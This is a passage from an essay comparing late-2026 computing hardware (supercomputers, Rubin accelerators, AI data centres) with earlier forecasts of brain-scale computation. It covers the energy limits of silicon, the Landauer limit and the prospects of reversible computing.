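Bostrom assumed that computing power would double every twelve to eighteen months, and it did until 2018. Growth has slowed since, partly because the money has gone elsewhere. Only 27 of the 500 machines in the November 2026 ranking were new, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

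These speeds come from the Linpack test, in which the computer solves a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Linpack suits supercomputers because it lets them do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. A second test, HPCG, requires much more data from memory for the same amount of arithmetic, and on it LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10^16 operations per second, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. That is the highest HPCG score on the list, so no ranked supercomputer has reached 10^17 operations per second on this test.

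### One chip and one data centre in late 2026

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need. NVIDIA lists its Rubin accelerator at 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers, both within the range of estimates for the brain. With 64-bit numbers, the same chip reaches 3.3 × 10^13, a third of the low estimate.

Whether one chip counts as brain-scale therefore depends on the precision. Low precision seems fair for Bostrom's high estimate, since he assumed that each nerve signal carries 5 bits.

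The research group Epoch AI measures data centres in "H100-equivalents", after an older NVIDIA chip that peaks at about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. It projected that several sites, including SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, would each have about a million H100-equivalents by late 2026. That is about 10^21 operations per second, or the computing power of between 10,000 and 10 million brains. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

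Drexler's cooled, sugar-cube-sized rod-logic computer was meant to reach the same speed on 100 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Colossus 2 can draw about 946 megawatts for its computers alone, over 9,000 times as much. The largest site, run by Amazon for Anthropic, can draw 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

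### Smaller transistors, until the voltage stalled

Until the mid-2000s, chip makers improved silicon chips mainly by shrinking transistors. If they reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 70%, its capacitance also falls to about 70%, so the switching energy, CV², falls to about a third. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The chip then does almost three times as much work on the same power.

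This stopped working when the voltage could not be lowered any further. At room temperature, it takes at least 60 millivolts to reduce a transistor's current tenfold. This limit comes from thermal energy, kT, so better manufacturing cannot change it. Lowering a transistor's turn-on voltage by 0.3 volts would therefore multiply its leakage by about 100,000. In slides from October 2004, Frank warned that leakage would eventually outweigh the savings, and that shrinking transistors further would then make chips worse.

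*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) puts the lowest practical voltage at about 0.5 volts. Leakage is a serious problem even above that level. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would waste 520 watts, roughly the chip's whole power budget, if each leaked 10 nanoamps.

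If a transistor's dimensions shrink to 70% but its voltage stays the same, its switching energy falls only to 70%. Twice as many transistors then use 1.4 times the power at the same clock speed, so chip makers stopped raising clock speeds. The H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, slower than a fast desktop processor of 2003. Bostrom had expected silicon to reach its physical limit in about 2007, which was nearly right for voltage and clock speed.

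The energy used per calculation kept falling after 2000, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues report that the number of calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Over twenty years, the earlier rate gives a 10,000-fold improvement and the later rate a 170-fold one.

### More processors, fewer bits and closer memory

Engineers made up for the flat clock speeds with parallel processors. LineShine is about 16,000 times as fast as Blue Gene/L was in June 2005, because it has 210 times as many cores and each does about 76 times as much work per second. Summit got most of its speed from GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics, and had six in each of its 4,356 nodes, according to TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). Each GPU also does many calculations in parallel. An H100 does about 540,000 per clock cycle, though with 16-bit numbers, compared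 with four for a Blue Gene/L core.

Lower-precision arithmetic needs much less circuitry. A simple multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows with the square of the number of digits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one about 4,800. Shorter numbers also need less memory to store and less energy to move. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors because their results depend on thousands of numbers added together, and researchers have trained them with 8-bit and even 4-bit arithmetic.

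The third improvement was to move memory closer to the processor. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and connect to it through thousands of short wires. A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of this memory and can move 19.2 terabytes per second to or from it. It can still do about 400 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number, so it reaches its advertised speed only if it uses each number it fetches hundreds of times. This is possible when a neural network processes many pieces of text or many users' requests together, because the network applies the same stored weights to all of them.

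In 1998 Bostrom observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and concluded that speed, rather than memory, would be the bottleneck in simulating a brain. A Rubin accelerator has one byte for every 14,000 operations per second. Twenty-five of them would reach 10^17 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but their 7.2 terabytes of fast memory could hold only about a seventieth of the data for Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses at one byte each. Storing all of it in fast memory would take about 1,700 accelerators and 4 megawatts.

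### More money and more electricity

In 1998 Bostrom cited a 3-teraops machine that cost $94 million, and concluded that even "massive extra funding" would add little computing power in the short term. At that price, a machine capable of 10^17 operations per second would have cost about $3 trillion. Quartz (2026) reports that the four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would probably spend $600–700 billion in 2026. At 1997 prices, $650 billion would have bought about 2 × 10^16 operations per second, less than one Rubin accelerator delivers with 4-bit numbers. Money alone could not have reached 10^17, but once chips were cheap, spending on this scale could increase their number very quickly.

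Colossus 2 can do about 6 million times as many calculations per second as Blue Gene/L could at its peak in June 2005. It uses about 1,300 times as much power and does about 4,500 times as many calculations per joule. Much of the gain in efficiency comes from switching from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, NVIDIA's Rubin chip is only about 50 times as efficient as Blue Gene/L, although this comparison understates the progress because NVIDIA devotes little of the chip to 64-bit arithmetic.

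By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

### What 10^17 operations per second takes

NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin accelerators, which gives each one 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the rest of the building. Seventy-two fit into a rack, and a typical rack takes up about 1.45 cubic metres. The rod-logic figures come from Freitas. The last row uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that a 4-bit calculation takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, counting each switch as one erased bit.

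| Hardware | What counts as one operation | Power | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 64-bit | One addition or multiplication | 7.6 megawatts | 61 m³ (42 racks) |
| Rubin, 16-bit | One addition or multiplication | 62 kilowatts | 0.5 m³ (a third of a rack) |
| Rubin, 4-bit | One addition or multiplication | 7 kilowatts | 0.06 m³ |
| Rod logic, 1992 design | One processor instruction, precision not specified | 10 watts | 0.01 mm³, processors only |
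| Landauer limit, 4-bit | One calculation that erases 30 to 3,000 bits | 9 milliwatts to 0.9 watts | The limit sets none |

The silicon figures are peak speeds for hardware on sale, while the rod-logic figures are calculations for a machine that nobody has built. By these figures, rod logic uses about a six-thousandth of the power of 16-bit silicon and one fifty-billionth of the space. Silicon therefore lags the forecasters' designs much more in size than in energy use. Most of a rack is cooling equipment, power supplies, circuit boards and cables, and the transistors are a thin layer on the surface of each chip.

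If the high estimate is right, 4-bit silicon needs about 7,000 watts to do as many operations as a brain does on 20 watts. At the low estimate of 10^14, it would need only 7 watts.

### How far silicon is from the Landauer limit

Published figures for the gap range from about ten thousand to a million because they measure different things. The table below uses attojoules (aJ, 1,000 zeptojoules), femtojoules (fJ) and picojoules (pJ), each 1,000 times the one before.

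| What counts | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transistor, lowest practical energy | 10 aJ | 3,500 | Loss |
| One logic operation at the minimum voltage | 30 aJ | 10,000 | Romero and colleagues |
| One transistor in today's circuits | 60 aJ | 21,000 | Loss |
| One gate, 28-nanometre process | 0.66 fJ | 230,000 | Thornton |
| A Toffoli gate made of 16 transistors | 1 fJ | 350,000 | Loss |
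| One gate, 45-nanometre process | 2.1 fJ | 720,000 | Thornton |
| One 16-bit calculation | 150 fJ | 52 million | Ho and colleagues |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ | 210 million | Ho and colleagues |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 pJ | 1.7 billion | Ho and colleagues |

The ten-thousandfold gap applies to the best that conventional silicon could do at its minimum voltage. The millionfold gap is Thornton's round number for present CMOS, and the gap for his 45-nanometre gate is close to that. The 45-nanometre process is well over a decade old and runs above the minimum voltage.

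The single-gate figures all exclude long wires, which use more energy than the transistors in a modern chip. Ho and colleagues put a wire's capacitance at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, a value that hardly changes as chips shrink. At 0.65 volts, charging 1.4 microns of wire takes as much energy as switching one of today's transistors, and charging a centimetre takes about 7,000 times as much.

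Silicon cannot get close to the Landauer limit because its signals have to be reliable. In *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, Frank (2005) calculates that an energy barrier must be about 40 kT, or 1 electron-volt, to keep the chance of heat carrying an electron over it below one in 10^17. Every electron in the signal needs such a barrier, and Frank doubted that ordinary transistors could work with many fewer than 100 electrons. At 1 electron-volt each, 100 electrons require 16 attojoules, or 5,600 times the Landauer limit. This energy is close to the lowest figures in the table.

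Estimates of how much conventional silicon can still improve also depend on what they count. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) estimates that low-level circuits can improve by about a factor of ten before reaching their practical limit, and Loss's figures for a single transistor imply a factor of six. Ho and colleagues consider the whole calculation, including the wires and control circuits, and arrive at a factor of about 200. Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit calculations per joule. At that efficiency, 10^17 operations per second would take 21 watts, almost exactly what a brain uses and twice what rod logic would need. Their estimate was meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, so the close match with the brain is partly luck.

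Progress will be slow. In *Industry perspective*, Frank and Edwards (2025) describe the chip industry's public roadmaps as a "dire picture of diminishing returns" in the efficiency of logic gates. Frank works for Vaire, but the projections are the industry's own.

### Why the alternatives could not catch up

Frank wrote in 2005 that improving conventional chips was "a much easier and less disruptive path" than switching to reversible logic. He thought this was about to change because the industry was running out of ideas. Conventional chips remained the easier path for another two decades, although he was right that their efficiency would be hard to improve. He calculated that 2005 technology could reach at most about 10 billion double-precision (64-bit) calculations per second per watt, even in an ideal design. A data centre full of Rubin accelerators reaches about 13 billion. The industry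 made its gains mainly through parallelism and lower-precision arithmetic.

Like the reversible chips, every new device had to compete with ordinary chips that kept improving. Over ten years of development, ordinary chips would have become about 100 times as efficient at the pace before 2000, and 13 times as efficient at the slower pace since. Chip companies also had far more money to spend. Bostrom put the industry's research budget at $20–30 billion a year in 1997, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times Vaire's $10 million.

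Many of the proposed devices would also have improved only part of the machine. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found that wires accounted for about half the power a processor used for switching. A molecular switch that used no energy would have saved only the other half, unless the wiring also improved. Reversible logic recovers energy from the wires, but it needs new circuits, new design software and a new kind of power supply.

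A company that needed ten times as much computing could buy ten times as many chips. Existing factories made them, existing software ran on them, and the company knew in advance what it would get. GPUs needed new programs, but NVIDIA had been selling the chips to video-game players for years, so researchers could try them on AI very cheaply. Molecular computers had no such market to support them while they improved.

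Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Quartz reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme has about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of over $400 billion, or roughly $57 billion per gigawatt. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one gigawatt of equipment for five years would cost about $3.5 billion, or 6% of the investment per gigawatt. At these prices, buying twice as many chips to halve the electricity bill, as an adiabatic design might require, would cost far more than it saved. Efficiency is worth much more when a site cannot get any more power, because more efficient chips then let the owner do more computing with the same supply.

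AI models running on this hardware can write software and help with research. Loss, for example, used Claude and ChatGPT for mathematical exploration, programming and numerical analysis. Loss also points out that the models' demand for energy has renewed interest in reversible computing.

Loss's own proposal is a Toffoli gate that stores bits in the spins of single charge carriers in germanium. Small voltage pulses move one spin back and forth between two quantum dots, and it flips only if its two neighbours are in the right state. At 4 kelvin, the gate would lose about 4.8 zJ per operation. Refrigeration raises that to about 1.6 aJ, a hundredth of the minimum for a conventional Toffoli gate, but this estimate excludes the control electronics. The complete gate has so far only been simulated. In simulations, it takes 172 nanoseconds, or 315 clock cycles of an H100, and in the worst case gives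 a wrong answer about once in 190 operations.
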